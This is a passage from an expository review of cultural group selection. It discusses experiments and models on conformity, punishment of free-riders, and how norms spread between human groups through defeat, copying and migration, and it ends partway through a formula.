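Neighbouring groups can stay different for reasons other than conformity. Henrich and Boyd reject differences in environment as a general explanation, citing the Machiguenga and the Yora, who live in overlapping parts of the Peruvian Amazon with the same technology but have very different houses, marriage rules and attitudes to raiding. They take more seriously two other explanations, that groups may punish deviants or may have reached different solutions that are hard to abandon. For example, European shipbuilders did not take up Chinese hull designs because their skills and suppliers suited their own designs. Experiments are useful because they can remove these other reasons for doing what most people do.

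Solomon Asch's famous conformity experiments do not show whether people copy majorities in the way that keeps groups different. In the 1950s Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after his confederates had unanimously given a wrong answer, and many participants went along with them. This shows that majorities have influence, but unbiased copying also makes a common behaviour more likely to spread. Copying keeps groups different only if people adopt the majority's behaviour more often than in proportion to its share of the group. In the Asch results that *Conformists and mavericks* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2008) re-examines, fewer people gave the wrong answer than the confederates' share would imply. The paper does not conclude that Asch's participants were nonconformists, since they could also see the right answer for themselves.

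Their own experiment removed this conflict. Seventy students in Zurich repeatedly chose between a red and a blue "technology", one of which paid more on average. In each session, five players learned from their own earnings. The other players, 40 across all sessions, saw what those five had chosen but received no information about anyone's earnings, including their own, until the end. Of these 40, 28 said afterwards that they had tended to follow the majority, and their choices fitted conformist copying with an estimated *D* of 0.38. The other 12 hardly responded to the majority's choices. The more conformist players generally earned more, because the five they were watching improved with practice.

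This is good evidence that many people conform when the majority is their only guide. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* also describes an experiment closer to migration, in which participants who moved to a new group adopted its majority behaviour. Conformity is less apparent where little is at stake. *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* reports a study in an everyday setting, where people saw cards others had filled in and then chose whether to write or draw on their own. They were more likely to do what was common, but not disproportionately so. They also slightly preferred writing, which would gradually have raised its share to roughly 80% if each set of participants had seen the previous set's cards. A shared preference like this makes people more alike both within groups and between them.

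None of these choices involved a sacrifice for anyone else. The evidence for conformity is weaker in social dilemmas such as the public goods game. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West reported in 2017 that players preferred copying successful people to copying common behaviour, and that cooperation fell. This supports Smith's doubts about blind copying.

People differ, however, in whether they pay more attention to what most others do or to who has succeeded. In 2015 Pieter van den Berg, Lucas Molleman and Franz Weissing sorted participants into groups by this difference. In a social dilemma, the groups that paid more attention to the majority cooperated considerably more than those that paid more attention to success. This suggests that attention to the majority can protect cooperation when people don't mainly copy high earners, though paying attention to the majority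 is not the same as copying it disproportionately. The same reservation applies to the Hadza experiment, since unbiased copying could also explain why campmates gave similar amounts.

Conformist transmission is fairly well supported for choices between technologies but poorly supported for cooperation that requires personal sacrifice. Boyd and colleagues suggest that it may matter most for punishing free-riders, which requires less sacrifice. Where nearly everyone cooperates, there is hardly anyone to punish, so punishers lose little compared with people who don't punish, and even weak conformity could keep punishment common.

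## How punishment and norms keep groups different

Conformity is a weak defence for a costly custom, because people who copy high earners keep abandoning it. But if neighbours punish anyone who breaks the custom, by fining, beating or shunning them, those who keep it do better than those who don't, and copying success then protects the custom. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson worked out the consequences in 1992 in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. The title includes "or Anything Else" because the argument doesn't require the custom to be useful.

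Suppose that a group of 100 people has the same payoffs as in the worked case. Everyone starts with 10, each cooperator gives up 2, and full cooperation brings everyone another 10. The group now also takes 5 from anyone who breaks its norm of cooperation. Two other groups enforce different norms just as strictly. One requires a painful ritual in which each person loses 2 and nobody benefits. The other requires people to drive away traders. Each person loses 2 by doing so, and when everyone takes part, everyone loses another 3 in trade.

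| Norm | Payoff when everyone complies | Payoff of a lone violator | Payoff where nobody follows or enforces the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 18 | 14.9 | 10 |
| Perform the ritual | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Drive away traders | 5 | 2.0 | 10 |

A lone violator loses about 3 by breaking any of these norms, although the first norm nearly doubles everyone's payoff and the last halves it. Chudek and Henrich explain why in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*. Everyone shares the benefits of a public good, so the payoffs of compliers and violators differ only by the cost of complying and the penalty for not complying. A penalty that outweighs the cost of cooperating will therefore also outweigh the cost of following a useless custom, if the two costs are equal.

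Real punishment does not always favour cooperation either. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers point out in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* that people sometimes punish those who contribute to the common good.

Groups without a norm are stable too. Cooperating becomes advantageous only when about 40% of the group punish free-riders, so a single reformer will usually fail. Chudek and Henrich suggest that a new norm might first become common by chance, when a group splits, or when an influential leader sets the custom of a small founding group.

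Punishment can therefore keep groups different despite migration, because migrants do best if they cooperate after joining the cooperative group and stop cooperating after leaving it. Copying successful people, which destroyed cooperation in Mesoudi's second model, here leads newcomers to adopt the behavior of the group they join. A large enough influx into the cooperative group could still push the share of punishers below 40% before the newcomers had learned to cooperate.

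This does not explain why so many human groups cooperate. The people who drive away traders get a payoff of 5 and could each get 18 under a different norm, but none of them gains by changing alone. The "normative" version of cultural group selection therefore needs competition between groups to select among norms.

### Who pays for the punishing

The table leaves out what punishers lose by punishing. A person who cooperates but never punishes enjoys the same public good without that loss. If people copy those who do best, they will copy this second-order free rider, and punishers will become rarer until free-riding is advantageous again.

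Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, reject three usual explanations of how punishment can persist when it puts the punisher at a disadvantage. The first is that a state does the punishing, but people cooperated before there were states, and many small societies still do so with little help from one. The second is that punishing carries no disadvantage, but even a tiny one brings the problem back. The third is that people also punish those who do not punish, then those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end. Boyd had used this explanation in 1992, but he and Henrich now thought it resembled "a mathematical trick".

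Their own answer relies on the fact that punishers lose little where nearly everyone cooperates, because they rarely have to punish anyone. Boyd and colleagues later used the same fact in a simulation of groups in conflict.

In Henrich and Boyd's model, people first choose whether to cooperate. At stage 1 they can punish those who did not, at stage 2 they can punish those who did not punish at stage 1, and so on for a fixed number of stages. Even willing people fail to act with a small probability *e*. Afterwards people copy one another, partly by success and partly by conformity, and *a* is the weight of conformity, from 0 to 1. If cooperators and punishers are already common, people keep punishing at the last stage, stage *i*, when *a* is greater than roughly

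*e* × (*k*/*h*) × (*Ne*)ⁱ⁻¹

where *N* is the size of the group, *k* is what it costs to punish one person and *h* is what that person loses to each punisher.

In a group of 20 where people make mistakes 2% of the time and punishing lowers a person's payoff half as much as being punished, the strength of conformity, *a*, must exceed 1% with one stage of punishment, 0.4% with two and 0.16% with three. The threshold falls because people have to punish at the later stages only when several mistakes coincide. In a group like this, enough stages will make punishment stable however weak conformity is. Once punishment is stable at the last stage, punishing gives the higher payoff at the stage before, and so on back to cooperation itself. Conformity can also sustain cooperation when the penalties are a little too small to do so alone. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this may be why Americans pay more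 tax than the fear of being caught would explain.

Without any punishment, conformity would need a weight of more than one half to preserve cooperation. That contrast is less impressive than it looks because Henrich and Boyd divide each difference in payoffs by the largest difference that could arise. In their formula, a small cost of cooperating therefore requires as much conformity as a large one. The extra stages of punishment also do little for big groups. In a war party of 300 with the same rate of lapses, somebody nearly always lapses, and a second stage hardly lowers the required weight below 1%.

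But a 1% bias is still so small that the experiments that found no conformity about cooperation could easily have missed it. Those experiments therefore do not refute this model, although they do count against blind copying of cooperation itself. A bias this small would also be very hard to confirm.

Mathew and Boyd's study of Turkana raids shows that people without a state do punish free-riders in large group efforts. A warrior who hangs back or deserts faces fines and group beatings from his own community. The punishment doesn't prevent every desertion, but it only needs to deter enough warriors to keep cowardice rare. The study tells us less about why people take part in the punishment, a question on which theories differ.

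In older models, each person punishes regardless of what others do. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, argued that people often punish free-riders together, and do so when it is likely to work. In their model, punishers act only when enough others are willing to join, and punishing harms each of them less as more take part. When punishers are rare, they therefore avoid ruining themselves in hopeless attempts, which removes much of the difficulty of getting punishment started.

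### Generations of students

An experiment in California tested whether punishment that depends on numbers could become a custom. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had groups of ten students play ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round a player could contribute up to 50 cents, and the experimenters doubled the total and divided it equally among the players. If everyone gave 50 cents, each player gained 50 cents. If one player gave nothing and the others gave 50 cents, the free-rider gained 90 cents and each of the others gained 40.

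Players could also choose to punish, which took 10 cents from everyone whose contribution was too low. One punisher was not enough to deter free-riding. With four punishers, a lone free-rider gained 50 cents, the same as by contributing, and with five, the free-rider gained less. Choices were anonymous, but players wrote messages that Baum read aloud to the whole group.

Each group represented one generation. In one experiment, its members left written advice for the next group, and in the other, some of them returned to play with newcomers. Baum and Richerson ran eleven such lineages, some for more than a dozen generations, and varied the price of punishing between lineages. The last column of the table below is calculated from the players' payoffs. An extra contribution of 50 cents brings every player 10 cents, so a selfish player should pay 1 cent to punish if doing so has more than a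 10% chance of turning one free-rider into a contributor for one round.

| Price of punishing, per round | Average number punishing in the last three generations | Chance of converting a free-rider at which punishing pays |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 8.2 | any |
| 1 cent | 4.2 | 10% |
| 2 cents | 1.0 | 20% |
| 5 cents | 2.6 | 50% |

When punishing cost 1 cent, it declined over several generations in all four lineages, in some cases to nothing, and then recovered to about the level at which free-riding was no longer profitable. Baum and Richerson suggest that the groups may have learned from the decline why they needed to punish. They regard the later level as a group policy, because different players did the punishing from round to round and from one generation to the next. No such policy took hold when punishing cost more. One of the 5-cent lineages had about four punishers for three generations,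 and at least seven players in each of several successive groups advised their successors to punish, but the practice still faded.

Players did learn from their predecessors. The more a group's advice favoured punishing, the more people in the next group punished in the first round, before they had any experience of the game. Newcomers took no notice when one returning player called for punishment, but when two did, the rate at which newcomers punished rose from 14% to 38%. In one lineage, the habit of punishing little continued after the reason for it had gone. Baum and Richerson made punishing free in this lineage, where it had cost 2 cents. The first group that could punish for free still punished little, and it included five returning players who neither punished nor recommended it, but the next group punished a great deal.

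Baum and Richerson's results give less support to the idea that groups settle on different norms and keep them. They started some lineages with a strong bias towards punishing, either by reading out advice from a group in which nine of the ten members favoured it or by making punishment free for the first two generations. If a group's history determined its norm, these lineages should have kept punishing more than the others. They did not, and the price of punishing predicted the outcome much better than the starting point did.

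This was a hard test of Henrich and Boyd's argument, however, because players paid to punish in every round, even when everybody had contributed, so they never got the saving on which the argument depends. Nor could players punish others for failing to punish. The students also came from a single university, where contributions were high from the start, and the groups did not compete. Baum and Richerson note that shrewd free-riders still earned slightly more than anyone else, and that competition between groups might be necessary to sustain punishment in the long run.

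### Whether people have a psychology for norms

Players in Baum and Richerson's game could work out what punishing was worth, but outside the laboratory people enforce rules about food, dress and ritual whose value nobody has calculated. Chudek and Henrich propose that humans evolved a norm psychology, a set of mental mechanisms for identifying, remembering and following local rules and for reacting when someone breaks them.

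One account holds that the psychology behind norm-following evolved in two steps. As early humans came to depend on learned skills and on coordination, such as gathering at the same camp or using the same signal for a snake, selection favoured people who quickly recognised and adopted the habits of their community. Once some people began to punish those who departed from these habits, missing a rule became more harmful to the person who missed it. Selection then favoured people who noticed violations, felt shame at the thought of committing one and tried to make amends if they did. Such people would obey a harmful rule as readily as a useful one, because they respond to what the community enforces.

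A norm psychology would also explain why people punish at all. Smith reports Boyd's suggestion that the urge to punish rule-breakers evolved in small groups, where punishers gained directly when others behaved better. Larger groups could then rely on the same urge for projects in which no single punisher gains noticeably.

Some evidence is consistent with the idea that punishment and norms keep groups different. In experiments, many adults give up money to punish a selfish player they will never meet again. Chudek and Henrich also point to field reports of groups that have the same environment and technology but cooperate in different activities, some only in war and fishing and others only in house-building and ritual. This pattern is hard to explain if people simply do whatever their environment rewards.

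Smith finds the evidence for indiscriminate punishment weak. He observes that people who punish in repeated games often end up with more money, because the others start to cooperate, and that punishers gain a reputation for being trustworthy. Where researchers tested the two explanations against each other, participants punished when it was likely to bring them better treatment later, not whenever someone broke the norm. These results count against a simple urge to punish any violation. They are weaker evidence against Boyd's suggestion, since an urge that evolved because it benefited punishers in small groups might well remain sensitive to whether punishing benefits them. But a version of norm psychology that allows for this is difficult to tell apart from ordinary self-interest.

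### Rules that people design

If people punish for their own benefit, they may choose their rules for the same reason. According to this rival account, members of a group argue over norms and institutions, try to shape them to their own advantage and replace the ones that serve them badly. Because a person's fortunes often depend on the group's, the resulting rules tend to be good for the group as well, even without competition with other groups.

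Smith's main example is Alanya, a fishing village in Turkey that was exhausting its stocks in the 1970s. After about ten years of trial and error, the villagers settled on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheating easy to detect. They did not copy it from a more successful village, and no rival pressured them to adopt it. In the table of norms above, a group with a payoff of 5 stays there because no member gains by changing alone. The villagers escaped a similar position by talking to one another and changing together.

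Designed rules can also deal with second-order free riders. In many communities that manage a shared forest or water supply, whoever catches an offender keeps the fine, so enforcement becomes a source of income. Other groups exclude people with bad reputations from future dealings, which takes little effort. In a model by Simon Powers and Laurent Lehmann, people who invest voluntarily in such institutions can build them where none existed. But a rule that lets enforcers keep fines works only if other people respect it, so the model of designed rules also needs an explanation of why they do.

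Smith also doubts that norms govern behaviour as closely as the theory requires. The Mukogodo of Kenya say that sons are preferable to daughters, a norm they probably borrowed from higher-status Maa-speaking neighbours, but Mukogodo parents invest more in their daughters. They are poor by local standards, which makes it hard for their sons to marry, so favouring daughters is likely to bring them more grandchildren. Researchers have found the same mismatch among Tibetan herders.

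These cases show that a stated ideal can be a poor guide to conduct, but they are weaker evidence about norms that people enforce. If nobody disapproves when a Mukogodo mother favours her daughter, the preference for sons is not an enforced norm, and the 1992 model would predict that people ignore it. Smith notes that parents do not need norms to decide how to treat their children. He also lists cases in which practice follows the rule closely, including food-sharing among the Samburu of Kenya and *osotua*, a Maasai relationship in which people help a partner in need.

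Evidence from the content of norms is also inconclusive. If punishment can stabilise any norm, there should be many pointless and harmful ones. A survey of 60 cultures found that people everywhere approve of much the same things, including helping relatives, returning favours and being brave. Smith takes this as evidence that people choose norms for their usefulness, but he concedes that groups with worse norms may have disappeared, as cultural group selection would predict. The survey also concerned very general values, and two peoples who both admire bravery can still differ over whether a man who stays home from a raid should be beaten.

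Observations at a single point in time probably can't settle the matter, because both accounts predict that most surviving groups have fairly useful norms. Histories of how rules changed are more informative. If the design account is right, a group whose circumstances change should revise its rules fairly soon, even without a successful neighbour to imitate. If norms are as stable as the 1992 model implies, groups should often keep a rule that most members can see is bad until a rival group defeats them or they copy a rival's rule. Smith cites studies in which cooperation among foragers changed within one generation. This supports the design account, although people may adjust how much they share without changing the rule about sharing.

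Smith also discusses Elinor Ostrom's history of groundwater in California, which includes both processes. Water users in one area negotiated limits on pumping without any pressure from competing groups. Surrounding districts later borrowed and adapted the rules, and Smith accepts that this borrowing could count as cultural group selection. A researcher who arrived after the rules had spread would have found similar, useful rules in several districts, but could not have told from the rules alone which district had designed them and which had copied them.

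## How competition spreads norms from one group to others

The Californian districts copied their neighbours' groundwater rules and kept their land and their members. A norm can also spread because a group without it loses a war and breaks up, or because people leave such a group for one where they expect to live better. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, treat faster population growth as another route. A group whose members raise more children can form new groups that keep its norms, even if it never fights and no other group copies it.

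### Defeat and dispersal

Much of the argument about defeat relies on evidence from New Guinea. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published figures on how often clans there died out. According to Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, the rate varied among peoples from 1.6% to 31.3% of clans per 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7%. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites the same study for a rate of 10%.

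A clan can die out even though most of its members survive. The Mae Enga lost about 18% of their clans per generation. A clan typically disappeared after losing a war to a neighbour, and most of its members scattered to other clans where they had relatives. In other cases the survivors join the winners, sometimes by force. Either way, the defeated group stops passing on its norms, and the survivors' children grow up with the norms of their hosts.

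Refugees could in principle weaken a host's norm. In the earlier example of a group that punishes free-riders, members did better by cooperating as long as about 40% of the group punished. A host clan in which everyone punishes could therefore take in about 1.5 non-punishers for each of its own members before the share of punishers fell below that level. When a defeated clan scatters among several hosts, each host receives far fewer than that.

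Defeat can also change a group's norms without breaking up the group. Boyd and colleagues give the example of Japan, which moved from a militaristic to a more pacifist morality after losing the Second World War. But luck can decide so much of a war that the outcome is an unreliable test of norms. Boyd and colleagues say that the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway might easily have gone the other way, and that the Japanese might then have learned that militarism pays.

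The table shows how long a norm would take to rise from 10% to 90% of clans through defeat at the New Guinea rates, if only clans without the norm broke up and settlers from a randomly chosen surviving clan took over each empty territory. Under these conditions, if a share *e* of the clans without the norm break up in each generation, the ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *e*) per generation.

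| Clans without the norm that break up per 25 years | Time to rise from 10% to 90% of clans |
|---|---|
| 1.6% | about 6,800 years |
| 10% | about 1,040 years |
| 16.7% | about 600 years |
| 31.3% | about 290 years |

These times are optimistic because the calculation assumes the norm protects a clan completely. If 15% of clans with the norm and 18% of clans without it break up per generation, the same rise takes about 3,000 years. The New Guinea rates alone do not show whether the clans that died out had worse norms than the survivors or were smaller or unluckier. Even at the median rate and with complete protection, defeat is too slow to explain a norm that spreads within a lifetime.

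Turchin raises a further difficulty about scale. The clans that destroy one another in New Guinea mostly belong to the same people and speak the same language. If neighbouring clans also share a norm, one clan's victory over another does not spread that norm to people who lack it, however often clans die out. Whole language groups have rarely died out, and the island still has more than 1,000 languages. Turchin argues that rugged mountains and dense forest keep the wars small, whereas on open grassland, such as the Eurasian steppe, a few peoples spread their languages over thousands of kilometres.

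However, the survival of so many languages is only a rough guide to whether norms have survived. Communities of the same people can differ in how they cooperate, as the Pahari Korwa villages did, so a war between clans may still replace one norm with another. Norms can also spread between language groups when people copy them.

### Wars in simulated populations

In a simulation published in 2003, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues examined whether war between groups could sustain punishment. Each simulated person was a free-rider, a cooperator who did not punish, or a cooperator who punished free-riders at a personal cost. Occasionally a group fought another group chosen at random, and the group with more cooperators was more likely to win. A copy of the winning group replaced the losing group. People then copied those with higher payoffs, mostly within their own group, and sometimes switched behaviour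 at random.

War kept cooperation and punishment common at rates of conflict the researchers considered plausible, as long as people copied success quickly relative to how fast groups mixed. Second-order free riders, who cooperate but don't punish, made punishment decline inside every group, but only slowly where nearly everyone cooperated. Groups that had lost many of their punishers gained more people who didn't cooperate, and then lost wars to groups that had kept their punishers.

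Cooperation in this simulation therefore depends on continuing competition between groups, unlike in the "normative" version of cultural group selection. During a long peace, punishment would decline, and free-riding would then increase.

Laurent Lehmann and his co-authors suspected that the result depended on a simplifying assumption that anyone who copied a punisher also became a cooperator. In 2011, Boyd and colleagues reran the simulation with people copying cooperation from one person and punishment from another. There were 128 groups of 128 people, and 1% of the people copied came from the population at large. After 1,000 periods, about 90% of people cooperated and about 40% punished. Punishers were no more likely to cooperate than others in the same group, but groups with more punishers had more cooperators, which was enough for war between groups to preserve both behaviours. Punishment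 nearly disappeared when people copied success only slowly.

The same paper contains a simpler simulation without punishers or battles. It has 50 groups of 1,000 people, an outside copying rate (*m*) of 0.02, and two norms. Each norm benefits its followers more than the other would when more than half the group follows it. One norm also protects the group from dying out. A group's chance of dying out in a given year is 1.5% multiplied by the share of its members who do not follow this protective norm. When a group dies out, settlers from a single surviving group replace it. At the start, everyone in one group follows the protective norm, and nobody else does.

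The protective norm spread even though it did not raise anyone's everyday payoff. The groups stayed sharply different throughout, with a relatedness of about 0.8, because each group held firmly to its norm. A rough calculation from these settings suggests that the norm would, on average, reach half of the groups after about 300 years and nine tenths after about 450.

Boyd and colleagues chose the extinction rate to roughly match the New Guinea data. But at 1.5% a year, a group without the norm has a 31% chance of dying out within 25 years, which is the top of the New Guinea range. Nearly all the simulated groups start without the norm. At the median New Guinea rate, the norm would take about twice as long to spread. The New Guinea rates are also for clans, which Turchin describes as very small groups, and it is doubtful that groups of 1,000 break up as often.

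### Resettlement without any advantage

Frequent extinction can change the differences between groups even when no custom is better than any other. In *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity*, Premo and Kuhn (2010) asked whether the repeated extinction of small groups could explain why early stone tools kept much the same few forms for hundreds of thousands of years. Some archaeologists have instead inferred that early humans were unable to innovate, and others that they were extremely conformist.

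One simulation had 100 groups of 25 people on a grid. In each generation, every group had some chance of dying out. When one did, half the members of a randomly chosen neighbouring group moved into its place, and both halves grew back to 25 within one generation. People learned only from their own group, and new variants came only from occasional small mistakes in learning. In some runs people copied a random member of their group, and in others they copied the most common variant.

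The extinction rate strongly affected the total diversity of customs, the differences between groups and the speed of cumulative change. In some cases the effects looked like those of conformity, so an archaeologist who finds the same tools over a wide area cannot conclude that their makers copied the majority.

Resettlement can make groups more alike or more different. The settlers bring their old group's customs, so the new group begins as a near copy of its neighbour. But a small party of settlers may not be representative of the group it left. Suppose that 15 of the 25 people in a group follow a custom, and that 13 people chosen at random leave to found a new group. The share of settlers who follow the custom will typically differ from 60% by about 10 percentage points by chance. If 500 people leave a group of 1,000 in which the same share follow the custom, the typical difference is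 only about 1.5 points. Extinction and resettlement may thus create new differences among small bands while mostly making larger groups more alike.

A norm may be common across a region because the group that held it happened to be next to several empty territories, which complicates the evidence for competition. A norm can also spread because its group succeeded for other reasons. A clan that wins its wars because its warriors turn up to fight will spread its marriage rules and food taboos along with its punishment of cowards.

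### Copying successful neighbours

Copying can spread norms faster than conquest, because no group has to collapse first. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), Boyd and Richerson modelled people who imitate successful individuals, sometimes in other groups. In their model, beneficial norms could spread rapidly, and norms that arose in different groups could combine in one group. Copying is also more selective than conquest, since a group can take single norms from different neighbours and leave the rest.

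Many useful norms, like stag hunting, benefit their followers only once enough people adopt them, so a norm can make one group rich without spreading to others. Boyd and colleagues explain that its spread depends on which other groups people learn from. If people sample all groups at random, they rarely meet anyone from the successful group. If they learn only from nearby groups, the successful group's neighbors meet its members often, and the norm may become common enough among them to benefit those who follow it.

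This example uses the payoff rule from the 2011 paper. One of 500 groups has the norm. If a share *p* of a group follows the norm, members who don't follow it receive 1 + 0.5*p*. Followers receive an additional 0.2(*p* − *t*), which is a loss when *p* is below the threshold *t*. In each round, everyone meets one other person, who comes from another group 2% of the time. People switch to the other person's behaviour with a probability of one half plus half the amount by which that person's payoff exceeds their own. With a threshold of 25%, someone from a group without the norm who meets a member of the group with the norm has an 82.5% chance of adopting it.

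The table shows what happens to the norm in a group that begins without it. In the second row, one of the group's two neighbours has the norm and the other does not. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the 2002 paper.

| Source of outside examples | Norm pays above 25% | Norm pays above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the other 499 groups | stays below 0.1% | stays below 0.1% |
| The two neighbouring groups | passes 25% after about 60 rounds, then takes over | stays below 10% |

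Once the first neighbour has adopted the norm, it becomes a successful example for the next group to copy, and so on down the line. If each round is a year, each group takes a few generations to follow, although the speed depends heavily on how much groups copy outsiders. In a single line of 500 groups, the norm would take more than 10,000 years to rise from 10% to 90% of the groups, even if it spread in both directions at once. That is longer than any of the times in the table on defeat. If the groups were spread over an area instead, the norm would need far fewer steps, but one successful neighbour among many would have less influence.

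In the right-hand column, where the threshold is 50%, copying fails to spread the norm. People drop it faster than they pick it up from the neighbouring group, even though that group is 60% better off. The defeat of a group can still spread norms that neighbours would never copy. The norm in the 50-group simulation had the same threshold, but it spread because settlers who all followed it moved into empty territory, so it started there above the threshold.

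People also cannot copy what they cannot see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts two practices that might help a gang of lobster fishers. Rival gangs can see antennas on boats and conclude that radios are useful, but they cannot see a good bookkeeping system. Good bookkeeping may still spread if gangs without it tend to fail. Many norms of cooperation probably fall between the two, since a visitor can see that a village is prosperous long before learning how it deals with people who shirk.

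Some readers doubt that copying counts as group selection. Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, asks whether a norm must benefit individuals to spread inside the new group. In this model, the norm does benefit individuals once enough people follow it. Below that threshold, individual advantage cannot spread the norm, and people adopt it because the neighbouring group is prosperous. Readers who reserve "selection" for births and deaths may prefer to call this process diffusion. Under either name, the prediction is that norms should flow more from better-off groups to worse-off ones than in the opposite direction.

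### Moving to a better group

People can also move to a neighbouring group and live under its norms instead of importing them. Boyd and Richerson discussed this route in their 2009 paper *Voting with your feet*, and they consider it very important in the modern world. In *How much was migration a creative force for culture change?*, Hawks quotes their view that immigration now produces far more cultural evolution than conquest does.

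Migrants spread the host group's cooperative norm only if they adopt it after they arrive. Suppose that a cooperative group and an uncooperative group each have 1,000 members, and that 5% of the uncooperative group's remaining members move to the other group in each generation. After about 14 generations, half of the uncooperative group has left, and three quarters of all the people live under the cooperative norm. Those who stay keep the uncooperative norm. If the cooperative group runs short of land, its advantage will narrow and fewer people will come.

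A popular group could also grow faster than it can teach its norm. Suppose newcomers equal to 10% of the group arrive each year, and none of them punish free-riders at first. If 10% of non-punishers adopt the norm each year, the share of punishers settles at 55%, which is enough for cooperators to do better than free-riders in the earlier example. If only 4% do, the share falls to 31% and free-riders do better. Newcomers destroyed cooperation in a similar way in Mesoudi's second model, unless conformity was strong.

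Migration also has to run mainly towards the better groups. Hawks cites an estimate by the anthropologist Joseph Birdsell that 14% of marriages among Australian hunter-gatherers were between members of different tribes. That is a lot of movement, but if tribes exchange spouses in equal numbers, the marriages only make the tribes more alike. A count of migrants is therefore poor evidence for this route unless it also shows which groups gained people and which lost them.

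Not everyone who would like to move can. Rice farmers in Bali belong to irrigation associations called subaks, which coordinate planting. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* considers whether farmers moved to places where good coordination had raised the harvest, which would have spread the successful practices. This is plausible, but there is little evidence that it happened. One reason may be that property rights limited where farmers could find new land.

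In a 2006 experiment, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let players choose between a group that allowed punishment and one that did not. Rebers and Koopmans cite the experiment to support the claim that groups sustain more cooperation when their members can punish. A group that punishes free-riders can attract people only if the extra cooperation is worth more to them than the risk of punishment. But the players could change groups without leaving behind fields or relatives, whereas a Balinese farmer who preferred the rules of a subak across the valley might still have stayed where his land was.

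## Objections from inclusive fitness theory

Copying can pass a norm to people unrelated to its followers, so a norm can spread even if its followers raise no more children than others. Some inclusive fitness theorists, whose work builds on Hamilton's rule, argue that copying often makes it harder for altruism to evolve, and that competition between groups adds nothing to their existing explanations.

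### When copying favours harm

*Cultural Transmission Can Inhibit the Evolution of Altruistic Helping* (Lehmann, Feldman and Foster, 2008) compares genes and culture in the same imaginary population, made up of very many groups of equal size. Helping leaves the helper worse off and creates a benefit that the other members of the group share equally.

Help that reduces the helper's own reproduction cannot spread through genetic evolution alone in this population, even though relatives tend to live together. Each group has room for a fixed number of adults, so when a helper's relatives raise more children, many of those children take places from one another. Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that this competition exactly cancels the advantage of helping relatives. The problem did not arise in the worked case because group A could grow.

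Culture can make it easier for helping to evolve if helping affects how many children people raise. Suppose everyone in a very large group has an 80% chance of copying the group's leader and otherwise copies a random member. Relatedness is then 0.8² = 0.64. If 10% of people move each generation, helping spreads when its benefit is more than about four times its cost.

Lehmann and colleagues got the opposite result when helping affected whom people copy instead of how many children they raise. For example, someone might give money to a neighbour in need while everyone else imitates the wealthy. A child who moves away frees a place at home, but a villager whom an outsider copies stays and remains a model for the people there. A helper who enriches her neighbours therefore makes them more successful rivals for imitation. In groups of 100 with an outside copying rate (*m*) of 0.02, costly help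 can spread only if relatedness is above 0.33, but copying produces a relatedness of only about 0.20. Even help that costs nothing slowly declines. A habit of harming others can spread if it takes more than about two units from each neighbour for every unit it costs the person doing the harm.

These results assume that everyone reconsiders their behaviour at the same time. If people do so one at a time, costless help becomes neither more nor less common, but costly help still declines.

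Conformity worked against helping in a companion model. Lehmann and Feldman (2008), in *The co-evolution of culturally inherited altruistic helping and cultural transmission*, assumed that people form new groups at random in every generation. In one comparison, groups had five members and the benefit of helping was 100 times its cost. At the start, a fifth of the population helped. A fifth also learned from their group after childhood, while the rest kept their parents' habits. Helping disappeared when the learners followed the majority but spread when they copied group members at random. The conformity was extreme, however. In a group where two of five members helped, a conformist took up helping only 12% of the time, compared with 40% for a random copier.

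### When groups hold on to their norms

Boyd and colleagues replied in 2011 that their argument concerned norms that, once common, benefit those who follow them, and that they had never claimed that every kind of cultural transmission favours cooperation. They thought that Lehmann's group had assumed copying too weak for such norms to keep groups different.

They restated a condition that Lehmann's group had derived for these norms. The payoffs have the same form as in the earlier example of copying between neighbouring groups. Everyone gains *gp* and followers receive an additional *s*(*p* − *t*), where *p* is the norm's share of the group and *t* is the share above which it pays. If payoffs have only a weak effect on copying, a rare norm spreads when

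*st* < *R*(*s* + *mg*) / [1 − *R*(1 − *m*)], with *R* = 1/[*nm*(2 − *m*)].

The left side is what a follower loses while the norm is rare. The right side is the gain through relatedness, *R*, which in this case comes from group members having learned from the same person. That becomes less likely as the group size, *n*, increases. At *m* = 0.02, *R* is about 0.25 in groups of 100 and 0.025 in groups of 1,000. (The formula is approximate, and a more exact one gives the 0.20 mentioned above for groups of 100.)

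With *s* = 0.2, *t* = 0.25 and *g* = 1, values from one of Boyd and colleagues' simulations, the left side is 0.05. The right side is 0.074 in groups of 100 but 0.006 in groups of 1,000. The norm can therefore spread among small groups but not among large ones, whose cooperation cultural group selection is supposed to explain.

Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 people, again with *m* = 0.02, to show how relatedness changes when payoffs strongly affect whom people copy. Half the groups began with one norm and half with another, and each norm gave higher payoffs where it was common. When payoffs hardly affected copying, relatedness fell from 1 to about 0.2 and most groups became mixed. When payoffs had a strong effect, relatedness settled near 0.8 because nearly every group kept a large majority for one norm. Relatedness declined with group size only when the effect of payoffs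 was weak.

A simplified calculation from their copying rule explains the difference. For very large groups it gives

FST = 1 − 2*m*/(*βs*),

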